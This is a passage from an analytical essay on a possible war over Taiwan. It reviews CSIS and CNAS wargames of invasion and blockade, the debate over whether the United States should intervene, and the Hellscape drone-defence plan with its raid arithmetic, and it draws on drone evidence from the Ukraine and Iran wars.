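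The team's advice about attacking mainland China also changed somewhat between the two sets of games. In 2023 they told the Pentagon not to plan on such attacks, because a president might forbid them for fear of escalation. In 2024, after attacks on the mainland had provoked no nuclear response in the games, they wrote that war plans should accept more of the risk of escalation. Fifteen games are limited evidence for that advice, especially because the designers deliberately kept political leaders in the background.

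Nothing in the games suggested that a larger American arsenal would have stopped the China teams, who knew that the United States could devastate their country and took the risk anyway. Matthew Cancian used the games to revisit this question in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), when a growing number of experts, contractors and politicians wanted more warheads than the current modernisation provides.

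### Twenty weeks of blockade

In July 2025 the same three researchers published *Lights Out?*, a set of 26 games in which China blockades Taiwan in 2028. In 21 of the games, they fixed in advance how far each side would escalate. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked. At the lowest level, China's coast guard and maritime militia board merchant ships without opening fire. At higher levels, China adds submarines and mines, attacks ships openly at sea, or fights a wider war that includes strikes on Taiwan and on American forces. The defenders' responses range from Taiwan using force only near its own coast to the United States striking mainland China.

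The team worked through each blockade week by week, for up to 20 weeks. They calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply and economy. Food was not a problem, but without new deliveries, natural gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks.

Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard and militia by itself. But once China used submarines and mines, it sank 40 per cent of the ships bound for the island, even when Taiwan's forces did everything they could and the United States sent them munitions. When the US Navy escorted convoys, Taiwan usually stayed supplied, but often with terrible losses. In one run that the team presented at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), electricity production fell to 35 per cent of its peacetime level before recovering. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a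 hundred merchant ships, and each side in the war lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

Two of the five unrestricted games turned into a general war, with missiles hitting mainland China, Guam and Japan. Cancian and colleagues conclude that a blockade is not a "low-cost, low-risk" option for China. It is also a poor way to prepare an invasion, because it warns everyone and China can lose ships it would need for the landing.

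### Different tools for different kinds of pressure

Drawing on their wargames, Cancian and colleagues advise governments not to "treat a blockade like an invasion". The United States has to fight within days if China invades, but they think it could wait a week or two before fighting a blockade while it assembles a coalition.

Resisting an invasion and breaking a blockade also require different equipment. To resist a landing, Taiwan needs mobile anti-ship missiles, ground-based air defences and sea mines, an approach known as the "porcupine strategy". To break a blockade, it needs warships and aircraft, which China destroys in the first hours of the invasion game. Taiwan cannot afford to prepare fully for both. At the launch, Jennifer Kavanagh, then at Defense Priorities, said that analysts had coached Taiwan for years to become a porcupine and that "those aren't the capabilities you would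 need in a blockade". She also doubted that buying equipment to break a blockade would help much, since Taiwan could never match China's forces.

Hardly any of the team's main advice for a blockade requires AI. The team recommends securing merchant ships and gas tankers, storing more fuel, protecting the power grid, arranging government insurance for shipping and practising convoys, which the US Navy has neglected since the Cold War.

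China's milder options are even harder to counter with weapons. Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet from 2015 to 2018, explained at the launch that a blockade is an act of war under international law but a quarantine is not. Beijing could present even a heavily armed quarantine as law enforcement inside its own country. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan* (2026), Eyck Freymann starts from such a quarantine and argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of crisis.

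Swift regretted that few people had studied blockades and even fewer had studied quarantines. The second premise therefore has the least evidence for the kinds of pressure that many specialists consider most likely. The coast guard runs suggest that Taiwan could cope with the mildest blockade on its own, as long as China did not respond by sending its navy.

### How far to trust a wargame

Wargames are best at showing which assumptions change the outcome. In the CSIS invasion game, access to Japanese bases greatly affected the outcome, while better training for American pilots made little difference because most aircraft never got the chance to fight in the air. These findings are useful even if the loss figures are wrong, because they compare runs played under the same rules. However, few runs changed only one assumption, so separating the effects took judgement.

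The results do not give a probability of victory, as the designers point out. They played the base case only three times. If China's real chance of winning were 50 per cent, three runs without a Chinese victory would still happen one time in eight. The runs were also not independent, because they shared one set of rules. If the designers overestimated how well ships can shoot down missiles, that error affected most of the runs. The designers also chose to play many more pessimistic runs than optimistic ones, which partly determined the share of runs each side won.

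The games are also limited by who played them. According to Military Times, retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials took part in the CSIS game. US-based specialists played China's high command in the CNAS game. They may know Chinese doctrine well, but they have never served a Communist Party leadership that fears losing power. This is a serious weakness in the nuclear game, whose main result depends on how such leaders would respond to defeat. Some researchers now have language models play crisis games, which allows many more runs but makes it even less certain that the players behave like real leaders.

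Classified Pentagon games reportedly go worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues offer several explanations. Official games often cover only the first few days, before American reinforcements arrive. Some are designed to test a plan against very bad conditions or to shake officers out of complacency. Many rely on umpires' judgement, and some may overestimate China's skill. They also argue that secret data can be misleading. Air Force tests predicted a 92 per cent hit rate for one air-to-air missile, but its hit rate in Vietnam was 13 per cent.

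These explanations are plausible, but Cancian and colleagues call them "informed guesses" and have an obvious interest in defending their own game. The officials who run the classified games may also know of Chinese weapons or American weaknesses that are not public. The CNAS game, at least, roughly agrees with the classified ones. An Air Force general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at the higher levels of command it "rhymes" with many things his service sees in its more detailed games. The public cannot settle the dispute without access to the classified results.

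Sponsors can also influence a game's design. The Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the invasion game, and a Pentagon grant paid for the research on nuclear use. Even so, the Pentagon-funded team recommended against adding more nuclear weapons to existing plans.

### A costly success, cited for and against fighting

Based on their results, Cancian and colleagues call on the United States to "strengthen deterrence immediately". They reason that if Beijing thinks Americans would refuse to bear such losses, it may attack. More missiles and shelters would reduce the losses required to win, making the threat to fight more believable.

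An article in Responsible Statecraft (2023), the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, used the same game to warn against war. It argued that an invasion would be an "enormous gamble" for Beijing, which would probably lose, and that China would therefore be likely to try it only if provoked, for example by American combat troops on Taiwan. It added that all sides would suffer enormous losses.

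The argument about costs is sound, but the claim that China would probably lose is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to stay out, since China failed in the CSIS game because the United States fought. When Taiwan stood alone, China won, and CSIS wrote that the outcome was "never in doubt". An invasion would look much more promising to Beijing if it were confident that the United States would not intervene.

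In *The Taiwan Fixation*, Jennifer Kavanagh and Stephen Wertheim (2025) argue that the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan, and their argument doesn't depend on China being defeated. They accept that losing Taiwan would hurt American credibility and make it harder for US forces to operate in Asia. But they think a war with China, even a successful one, would probably kill more Americans and destroy more wealth than any conflict since Vietnam, and perhaps since the Second World War. It might also lead to nuclear or cyber attacks on the United States itself.

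They fear that a president would fight anyway. A president who stayed out would certainly be blamed for losing Taiwan and for the economic collapse that followed, while one who fought would have a chance of winning. They point out that Lyndon Johnson escalated in Vietnam although he doubted that the war was necessary or winnable. They want the United States to give a future president another choice by helping Taiwan build its own defences, assisting it from a distance and planning to keep America's position in Asia whatever happens to the island. American forces would then stay out of the war if China invaded without attacking American bases or ships.

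The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* argues that Taiwan is not a vital US interest that would justify a war with China. It recommends that Washington eventually rule out direct intervention publicly, while continuing to deter Beijing from coercing the island.

In her 2026 Brookings Institution essay, Kavanagh adds that China's build-up has made intervention far more costly and risky than it was in 1979. She also notes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy acknowledges that China could in some circumstances achieve a balance of forces "so unfavorable" to the United States that defending the island would be impossible. CSIS's results are more hopeful, but they assume that Japan opens its bases.

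Most help sent to Taiwan from a distance would have to arrive before a war. In the CSIS invasion game, almost nothing could reach the island once the fighting began, and the United States lost about 2,000 soldiers in the air when it tried to fly in a brigade. This is consistent with Kavanagh and Wertheim's proposal that Taiwan strengthen its defences in peacetime. The CSIS team played the Taiwan-alone scenario only once, with something close to Taiwan's existing forces, so nobody knows how a much better-armed Taiwan would do.

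Supporters of deterrence object that ruling out intervention would make an attack more likely. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center argues that fear of American intervention has long held China back. According to the Taipei Times, she warned that Beijing could see 2026 as an opportunity to invade if it thinks the United States is indifferent to Taiwan. The year is almost over and China has not invaded, but that doesn't show she was wrong about what restrains it. Expected losses also matter to this argument, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Becca Wasser of CNAS asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine whether Americans were ready to accept "a carrier strike group sunk at the bottom of the Pacific".

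The disagreement is over how much an American promise to fight reduces the risk of war. Suppose the promise cut the chance of an invasion from 10 to 5 per cent, and the United States would keep its word and save Taiwan. The promise would then replace a 10 per cent chance of losing Taiwan with a 5 per cent chance of a war with China. That would be worth it only if the war were less than twice as bad for Americans as Taiwan's fall. If the promise cut the risk to 1 per cent, it would make sense even if the war were nearly ten times as bad.

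The wargames help to estimate the losses in a war over Taiwan, but they start after deterrence has failed, so they do not measure how much a promise to defend Taiwan or a military build-up reduces the risk of war. Swift complained at the CSIS launch that officials credit their own strategy whenever an attack does not happen, with "no science applied" to whether the strategy prevented it.

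## Calculations of what massed drones could do in the Taiwan Strait

The CSIS games did not test the third premise, that AI-enabled systems would change the outcome of a war. Other analysts have tried to calculate what a mass of cheap drones would do to a Chinese landing fleet. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a CNAS report, sets out the most detailed public plan for such a defense. It concludes that Taiwan could defeat an invasion "at the water's edge", but its published numbers cover only the first part of the battle, where missiles do most of the damage.

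### From four rings to a hellscape

The plan's layout predates its drones. *A Question of Balance*, a 2009 report by Shlapak, Orletsky and colleagues, came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces. It proposed that Taiwan defend itself with four rings of weapons. Long-range missiles would thin out the invasion fleet, and dense minefields would slow the remaining ships. Mobile units with short-range missiles would then attack the landing craft on their final approach, and other troops would fire on the soldiers coming ashore.

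CNAS cites a 2020 RAND report for the conclusion that hundreds of cheap, networked drones could guide long-range American missiles to the invasion fleet. RAND's *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020) considers how a "mesh" of such drones might survive air defences. Its preliminary conclusion is that if the drones were cheap enough to buy and launch, the United States could replace them faster than the enemy shot them down, until the enemy ran out of interceptor missiles. The mesh would also work without outside communications, which would make it harder to disrupt.

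Scout drones make missiles more useful but don't replace them. They could have helped the United States waste fewer of the roughly 450 anti-ship missiles it fired in the first week of CSIS's invasion game.

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) recommended drones with "relatively simple autonomy" that would attack the ships themselves. Its researchers studied recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and held a tabletop exercise to come up with ways of using drones around Taiwan. The exercise was meant to produce ideas, so it did little to test them. The researchers judged that China was better placed to use drones in an invasion than Taiwan or the United States, because it already had a large, varied and fairly cheap fleet. American drones would have to fly much further, so they would cost more. CNAS also concluded that drones "alone would not win a war".

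The word "hellscape" came from the American command in the Pacific. Admiral John Aquilino, then its commander, used it in public on 28 August 2023, at the conference where Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, and Responsible Statecraft's *US military promises 'hellscape' of drone swarming in future China war* (2023) quoted him the next day. Pettyjohn and Campbell are therefore wrong to write that his successor, the current commander Admiral Samuel Paparo, coined the term in June 2024. Aquilino may not have coined it either, since he introduced it as a term "that we use". Aviation Week's *Invade Taiwan?* reported that the command had developed the concept in secret over several years.

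Paparo made the word "hellscape" famous when he told the Washington Post that he would use drones to make the invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month" while other American forces got into place. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail* describes this as a delaying action and the first part of a much larger plan. Pettyjohn and Campbell's version is more ambitious, because the drones and Taiwan's other weapons would have to defeat the landing without American help. They argue that Taiwan can use cheap drones better than the United States can because its forces are already within range. If they are right, the plan is a reason to help Taiwan build drones, and only indirectly a reason for the United States to compete harder with China in military AI.

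### Four layers of defence

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to open the war by jamming satellite navigation, cutting Taiwan's networks and firing thousands of missiles. Taiwan could not stop most of the missiles, so its forces would hide and disperse, and would not fight at full strength until the Chinese fleet began to cross the strait.

| Layer | Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | What the machines must do on their own |
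|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Navigate without GPS and home in on any ship in a set area |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Mines laid by drones, medium-range attack drones, circling anti-aircraft missiles | Follow a programmed route to lay mines, or search a set area for aircraft |
| Final run | Last 5 km | Small piloted drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Keep flying at a target that an operator has chosen |
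| Beach | Shoreline | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles, armed ground robots | Much the same, or nothing if a wire connects drone and operator |

In the outer layer, the aerial drones would carry warheads of 50 to 100 kg. A warhead that size would rarely sink a ship, but it could wreck the radars and radios the ship needs to operate. Drone boats with at least 180 kg of explosive would ram ships at the waterline, where the blast is more likely to sink them. The boats would ideally have a range of about 750 km, so they could set out from Taiwan's east coast and approach from several directions.

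Each of these drones would attack the first ship that its own sensors found in its assigned area. Seeking out the most valuable ships would require up-to-date tracking and long-range communications, and Taiwan can't count on having either. Pettyjohn and Campbell acknowledge that attacking whichever ship comes first wastes weapons. Underwater drones could, like sea mines, let a few ships pass before striking, in the hope of hitting a better one. Finding the fleet as a whole is easier, since a drone flying at 60,000 feet well to the east of Taiwan could see across the entire strait.

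In the middle layer, the large Chinese ships would stop and send troops onward in landing craft and helicopters, which have much weaker defences. Drones would lay mines in the craft's path and lay more whenever China cleared a lane. Taiwan's current mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kg, too much for most drones to carry, so Taiwan would have to develop a mine weighing 50 to 100 kg. Groups of 15 to 20 attack drones would then converge on craft moving slowly through the minefield. Missiles similar to an Iranian design would circle overhead and search for helicopters and slower aircraft.

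About 20 landing craft at a time would make the final run. At 15 knots they would take almost 11 minutes to cover the last 5 km, and a hovercraft at full speed would take less than three. Soldiers on the shore could see the craft and steer small drones at them by camera. If jamming cut the link, "pixel lock", a technique from Ukraine, would keep a drone flying towards a target the operator had already marked on the screen.

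Craft that reached the beach would have to stay there to unload, which RAND's 2009 study estimated would take about an hour. Taiwan would mine the few exits from the beach and attack the troops as they cleared a path through the mines. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise against using artillery at this point, because the shells would set off the defenders' mines.

The plan depends on Taiwan's anti-aircraft missiles driving Chinese jets away long enough for launch teams to come out of hiding. China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours. If the missiles failed, many of the drones would never leave the ground, however good their software was.

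### Why the size of a salvo matters

A group of warships can shoot down only so many weapons at once, and it carries a limited number of interceptors. Naval analysts use the salvo equation to describe the first limit:

Ships lost = (weapons on target − weapons stopped) ÷ hits needed per ship

Suppose the defenders can stop 120 weapons and it takes two hits to disable a ship. A salvo of 100 weapons does no damage. A salvo of 150 gets 30 weapons through and disables 15 ships, while a salvo of 300 disables 90. Doubling the salvo from 150 to 300 therefore does six times as much damage. This is the best argument for buying cheap weapons in very large numbers, because a small stock might achieve nothing.

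Decoys help for the same reason. If 50 of the 150 weapons were unarmed and the defenders couldn't tell which, about 20 armed ones would still get through, enough to disable ten ships. Taiwan would inflict a third less damage, but a third of its drones could be replaced with cheaper ones.

The result also depends on whether the defenders can stop 120 weapons in every salvo or have only 120 interceptors in total. In the first case, two separate salvoes of 100 disable no ships. In the second, the first salvo uses up 100 interceptors and the next gets 80 weapons through, which disables 40 ships. Hamilton and Ochmanek's strategy of exhausting the enemy depends on the second case. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because ships can leave to reload and their guns and jammers are harder to exhaust than missiles.

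### What one raid would do

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that if Taiwan fired 100 attack drones, similar to the Iranian Shahed-136, and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles in one raid in the outer layer, it would damage about ten ships. The drones would account for only two or three of them.

Their method, which they explain in a note, follows RAND's 2009 study rather than the salvo equation. They multiply the number of weapons by four probabilities: that a weapon works, that it gets through the defences and hits, that it hits a ship no other weapon has already hit, and that the hit disables or sinks the ship.

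- Drones: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.5 ships
- Harpoons: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 50 = about 7.9 ships

All eight probabilities are assumptions, and the chance of getting through the defences is probably the most doubtful. For the Harpoons, the first two probabilities together mean that 45 per cent of the missiles fired hit a ship. In past attacks on alert ships that defended themselves, 27 per cent of missiles hit, and under the rules of CSIS's invasion game, about 6 per cent of subsonic missiles such as the Harpoon did. With the other assumptions unchanged, the 50 Harpoons would disable nearly five ships at the historical rate and about one at the CSIS rate.

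Pettyjohn and Campbell's calculation adds the drones' result to the missiles' result, as if the two had attacked on different days. It has no term for the main reason to mount a mixed raid, which is that 100 drones arriving with the missiles would plausibly distract the defenders and use up their interceptors.

Their method also makes damage proportional to the number of weapons, so 1,000 drones do ten times as much as 100. The salvo equation gives a different answer. In their raid, about 95 weapons work, and roughly half of those hit. Suppose the defenders could always defeat the other 48 or so, but no more. A raid half the size would then damage nothing, and one twice the size would damage about 30 ships instead of the 20 their method predicts. Their estimate may therefore be too pessimistic about large raids and too optimistic about small ones. Taiwan would do better to launch everything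 together, which is hard for scattered teams whose communications China has cut.

For scale, Pettyjohn and Campbell note that China has more than 140 major surface combatants, which are large warships such as destroyers and frigates. If every raid damaged ten ships, seven raids would damage half that number, at a cost of 700 drones and 350 Harpoons. This is only a rough yardstick, and it ignores a lot:

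- The 140 warships are not the invasion fleet. Troops would travel in landing ships and civilian ferries, and some of the warships would be elsewhere. Drones that attack any ship would also hit militia boats and decoys.
- Later raids would waste weapons on ships that were already out of action. If each raid damaged one in 14 of the ships still working, Taiwan would need about ten raids instead of seven.
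- The defenders would use up interceptors, which would help the later raids, but they would also learn how the drones behave.
- China would attack the launchers before the first raid and between raids.
- Crews could repair some of the ships. On the other hand, China would need several crossings to land its whole force, so losing a ship for a few days early on could matter more than sinking it later.

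Missile supply is also a problem. In 2020 the US government approved the sale of 400 ground-launched Harpoons to Taiwan, and seven raids would use 350 of them. Taiwan also makes its own anti-ship missiles, but Pettyjohn and Campbell describe these stocks as limited. Doing the same damage with drones alone would take 28 raids and 2,800 drones.

Drones may still cost less than missiles for each ship disabled. A Harpoon costs about $1.4 million, so on these assumptions Taiwan would spend about $9 million on missiles per disabled ship. Disabling a ship would take 40 drones, so drones would be cheaper if each cost less than about $220,000. Simple one-way drones should cost much less than that, even with better guidance. The calculations therefore support buying drones, but for their low cost and as an addition to missiles.

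These calculations do not show that Taiwan could stop an invasion. Pettyjohn and Campbell publish no estimate of losses for the other layers, where they expect the attacks to be heaviest, and small differences there would add up quickly. They cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, not counting civilian ships. If each of the first three layers stopped 10 per cent of the troops that reached it, nearly 14,000 would get to the beach. If each stopped half, fewer than 2,400 would. Taiwan's army could probably deal with the smaller force, but the larger one would be much harder, and nobody has published a calculation that shows which is closer to the truth. Pettyjohn and Campbell say that Taiwan should test and refine the concept.

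### The kind of AI the plan needs

A drone that has lost its radio link and GPS has to find its way to the right stretch of water and then steer itself onto a ship (terminal guidance). The first task mostly means following a programmed route. For the second, many Ukrainian drones use cameras and object-recognition software, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work far out at sea. They suggest giving each drone a small radar that locks onto any ship. Closer to shore, pixel lock might be enough. If it isn't, developers would have to train new software, probably on artificial images, because existing systems orient themselves by landmarks, which the sea lacks.

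Neither task needs anything like the most advanced AI models. Those models run in data centres, which a jammed drone cannot reach. They might help engineers write and test the drones' software faster, but a country with the best models could still lack a radar seeker that works in heavy seas. A lead in general-purpose AI is therefore a poor measure of who would win this battle. The number of drones, the quality of their sensors and their resistance to jamming would matter more.

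The Belfer Center's researchers also started from the problem of jamming, but they concluded that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons. The outer-layer drones would already count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because no person would select the ship they hit, but Pettyjohn and Campbell describe them as needing little more than a route and a seeker. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how difficult the targeting task is. Attacking any ship in a marked area is fairly easy for a machine, while telling a troop ship from a decoy or a neutral freighter is much harder.

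The easy version is acceptable only if everyone else has left the area. That might be true during an invasion, but not during a quarantine, when Chinese coast guard ships would be sailing among the merchant ships Taiwan wanted to protect.

More capable AI would still help. If better coordination kept the drones from hitting the same ship twice, and so raised the third probability in the raid calculation from 0.5 to 0.9, the 100 drones would disable 4.5 ships instead of 2.5. Taiwan could get the same result by firing 80 more drones, so the software is worth having only if it costs less than those drones. It would also have to work when the drones could barely communicate.

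Recognising targets could matter more. If one ship in five carried troops, ten random hits would damage about two troop ships, while drones that could pick them out might damage ten. This is the strongest technical case for better AI in the strait. But Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese militia boats to carry reflectors and give off false heat and radio signals to draw fire away from the important ships.

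The software in the American version of the plan would have to do more, at least as Naval News describes it. A navy programme called Project Overmatch would connect thousands of drones and combine their reports into one picture of the battle. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a more modest project in 2023 to develop an adapter and a software package, with monthly updates, that would let ordinary commercial drones continue part of a mission after losing contact. According to Aviation Week, the first version was due within 18 months. The DARPA project is closer to what Pettyjohn and Campbell want for Taiwan, and less likely to fail if jamming is as bad as they expect.

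Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large quantities of cheap, adaptable drones could allow the US military to deter or defeat an opponent with bigger forces. The drones they describe are "good enough" and cost far less than today's military equipment. Like Pettyjohn and Campbell's argument, theirs is a stronger case for expanding drone production than for racing to build the most intelligent machine.

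### Whether Taiwan could build it

Taiwan has few factories of this kind. It can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to a 2025 study by a Taiwanese research institute that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite. Ukraine was making about 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Taiwan's government aims to reach 180,000 a year by 2028. To get there from 10,000 in four years, output would have to more than double every year. The industry grew by nearly 80 per cent in value from 2023 to 2024, but four years of output growth at that rate would bring production to only about 105,000.

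These totals also mix very different machines. The 2,800 long-range drones in the calculation above equal less than four months of Taiwan's current output in number, but a factory that makes small quadcopters can't simply switch to aircraft that fly 300 km with a 50 kg warhead. Taiwan pays more for parts because it avoids Chinese suppliers, and it still depends on American technology.

Buying from the United States would be slow. Three American air defence systems that Taiwan has ordered should arrive in 2031. Yet Taiwan's special defence budget, worth NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion), reserves NT$900 billion for American systems and only NT$300 billion for weapons made in Taiwan. Pettyjohn and Campbell want more of the money to go to local drone makers, which would give them a reason to expand.

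Taiwan's armed forces would also have to learn to use the drones together. In 2024 CNAS advised them to develop software that passes what drones detect to artillery units, and to invest in terminal guidance for small drones. Two years later, Pettyjohn and Campbell found that Taiwan's published plans still treated drones mainly as scouts or as short-range weapons against troops and vehicles. The plans did not discuss drone boats or underwater drones, or explain how the different systems would combine to defeat a landing. Training mostly covered basic flying. Some of the AI that the plan needs may be simple, but someone still has to connect it to the people who launch the drones.

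Wes Hutto of the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as military design but doubts that Taiwan will carry it out. He doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but argues that armed forces buy jets and warships partly to show that their country is a proper state, which matters a great deal to a government that few others recognise. Taiwan has more than a hundred F-16 fighters but fewer than 50 of the larger long-endurance drones. Hutto thinks that only the complete loss of American protection might change Taiwan's priorities, and by then it could be too late.

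Hutto also doubts that the public would accept the plan. The two main parties disagree about whether China is a real threat, and one holds the presidency while the other controls the legislature. A country full of fortified positions might remind people of martial law, which many lived through. In a 2024 study, Taiwanese who had confidence in their armed forces were more willing to fight, and Hutto worries that replacing familiar weapons with drones could weaken that confidence. He admits that the study doesn't show that it would. The change could easily raise confidence instead, if people came to see jets as vulnerable and drones as effective.

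The argument about priorities is stronger, because Taiwan's purchases support it. Taiwan's politics have also limited asymmetric defence for almost two decades, beginning well before anyone proposed a hellscape. The fear of a return to martial law is more speculative, because Taiwan can hide missile launchers and train drone crews without military rule.

*Hellscape Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) answers some of these objections. It concedes that the defence ministry may resist, but says that President Lai Ching-te is pushing hard for change. Drones would take a fairly small share of the budget, so Taiwan could keep some of its traditional weapons. The technology is simple enough for Taiwan to make at scale, and Ukraine has shown that a smaller country can use it against a larger one. The paper presents the plan as a hedge in case the United States stays out.

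Hutto draws the opposite conclusion, that Taiwan still needs a clear American commitment and American money for drones. On present evidence, Taiwan's prospects without either look poor. China won the one CSIS invasion game in which Taiwan fought alone. Goldstein (2025), in *Target Taiwan*, also expects an invasion to succeed if the United States does not fight and Beijing accepts heavy casualties, because Taiwan lies within easy reach of Chinese missiles, aircraft and rocket artillery. Chinese bombardment could also destroy drones before launch, so Taiwan could mount a raid of 150 weapons only if that many survived.

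An obvious next step would be to replay the Taiwan-alone game with a hellscape in place, and then again with the same money spent on missiles and mines. That would test the third premise much more directly than the raid calculation does, but it would still leave out quarantines and other lower-level pressure, which Pettyjohn and Campbell say the plan is not suited to.

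## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show about a war over Taiwan

Pettyjohn and Campbell's raid calculation depends on guesses about how many drones work, get past the defences and hit a ship. Experience from the wars in Ukraine and Iran can replace some of those guesses. The wars support the third premise fairly well on cheap drones in large numbers, but much less well on AI.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

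Estimates of Ukraine's drone output in 2025 differ by almost a factor of two. CNAS has published both a rate of 200,000 a month, which would make 2.4 million in a year, and a total of 4.5 million. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million. Production was growing during the year and the monthly rate may describe only part of it, so about 4 million is the most reasonable figure, though nobody has audited it. The vast majority were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

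Zagorodnyuk also writes that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. If both figures are right, a soldier in a drone unit causes about 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. But drone units depend on infantry to hold the line, which forces the Russians to move in the open, where drones can find them.

CNAS notes that Ukraine used drone boats and anti-ship missiles together to deny the Russian navy control of parts of the Black Sea. This is the closest precedent for the outer layer of the Hellscape plan, and it supports buying both kinds of weapon. However, Ukraine wore down the Russian fleet over many months, and Taiwan would have only days to stop a Chinese one.

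### Hit rates, jamming and countermeasures

Russia claimed that by mid-2024 its Lancet attack drones, which cost $30,000 to $35,000 each, had hit 77.7 per cent of their targets, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026). Some Lancets carried smuggled Western computer modules for autonomous targeting. The claimed hit rate is probably too high. Stacie Pettyjohn warns in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that almost all published videos of drone attacks show successes. If Russia based its claim on such videos, and operators released footage of every hit but only a quarter of their misses, the true rate would be about 47 per cent.

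Pettyjohn found that electronic warfare, mainly jamming, was the most effective way to stop drones. Both sides mostly responded by buying more cheap drones, because protecting each one against jamming would have raised its price considerably. Another possible response to jamming is autonomous terminal guidance. Ukrainian forces were using Bumblebee drones with this guidance by early 2025. Ruzic reports that the drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and have made thousands more since.

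To show how much the software helped, a test would have to compare the same drone with and without terminal guidance under the same jamming, which a count of flights doesn't do. If one drone in ten hit its target without guidance and one in two hit with it, a guided drone would be worth up to five times the price of an unguided one. If jamming was light and guidance raised the hit rate from 40 to 50 per cent, a guided drone would be worth only a quarter more.

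Any advantage may also be brief. According to Ruzic, the Lancet's manufacturer fixes problems within weeks of operators reporting them, and Zagorodnyuk describes some Ukrainian changes that took days. Many Ukrainian units repair and modify their own drones. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service that had let Russian pilots steer drones at very long range. Drones stockpiled years before a war could therefore be out of date when it starts, unless their owners keep updating them.

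### Evolution or revolution

Pettyjohn argued in 2024 that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine but had not revolutionised war. People still piloted most of them, they were not broadly networked, and even large numbers of small drones could not match the firepower of artillery. Their most important use was finding targets for other weapons. Each side also copied the other's inventions too quickly for either to gain a decisive advantage.

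A trainer who had spent two years with Ukrainian forces replied in SOFX that unmanned systems were "unequivocally" a revolution. But the trainer used a dictionary definition that covers any sudden, radical change, while Pettyjohn used a stricter military one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war one of the largest military revolutions in history, according to The Insider's *General AI*. He has an interest in this view because he funded the Bumblebee and runs a company that supplies AI to Ukraine's forces.

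Zagorodnyuk makes a better case because he accepts the stricter definition of a revolution, as a change that makes established ways of fighting unreliable. Drones now spot large formations before they can attack, so Russia often sends forward only a handful of soldiers at a time. Control of the sky used to protect an army on the ground, but small drones can keep flying at low altitude no matter who controls the air above them.

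Evidence from 2025 and 2026 strengthens the case that drones have revolutionised war, at least on land. Pettyjohn wrote that artillery dominated the battlefield, but drone units now reportedly cause most of the casualties. She also wrote that drones were poorly networked, but Zagorodnyuk describes a Ukrainian system, Delta, that combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers so that units can attack within minutes of finding a target. Ukraine has reorganised its forces around these methods. Some European officials and analysts talk of Ukraine winning, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026).

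Autonomy has changed much less, although Pettyjohn listed it among the things that could turn the evolution into a revolution. Zagorodnyuk, who believes the revolution has begun, calls fully autonomous weapons "still immature" and says humans provide much of the intelligence behind the drones. If he is right, Ukraine transformed land warfare mainly through cheap production, skilled pilots and quick repairs. That is a good reason to copy Ukraine's industry, but it does not show that the side with the best AI wins.

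### Drones against air defences

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025. *The Perfect Swarm* (Biedrzycki 2026) reports that Israel intercepted nearly 90 per cent of incoming weapons but ran critically low on interceptors. It also argues, plausibly, that cheap Shahed drones opened gaps in Israel's defences for Iran's ballistic missiles, though the interception rate alone doesn't show this.

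Iran used the same weapons on a larger scale after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that by 2 March the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles aimed at it. Defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, but some destroyed American radars, and one attack killed six US service members.

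A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone about $35,000, so the defender can spend more than a hundred times as much as the attacker, though an interceptor that saves an expensive radar may still be worth its price. The shortage of interceptors is more serious. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 for the Patriot in 2025, fewer than the number of drones aimed at the Emirates in the first three days of the Iran war. Horowitz and Kahn warned that a long war could lead Washington to use stocks it needs to deter China.

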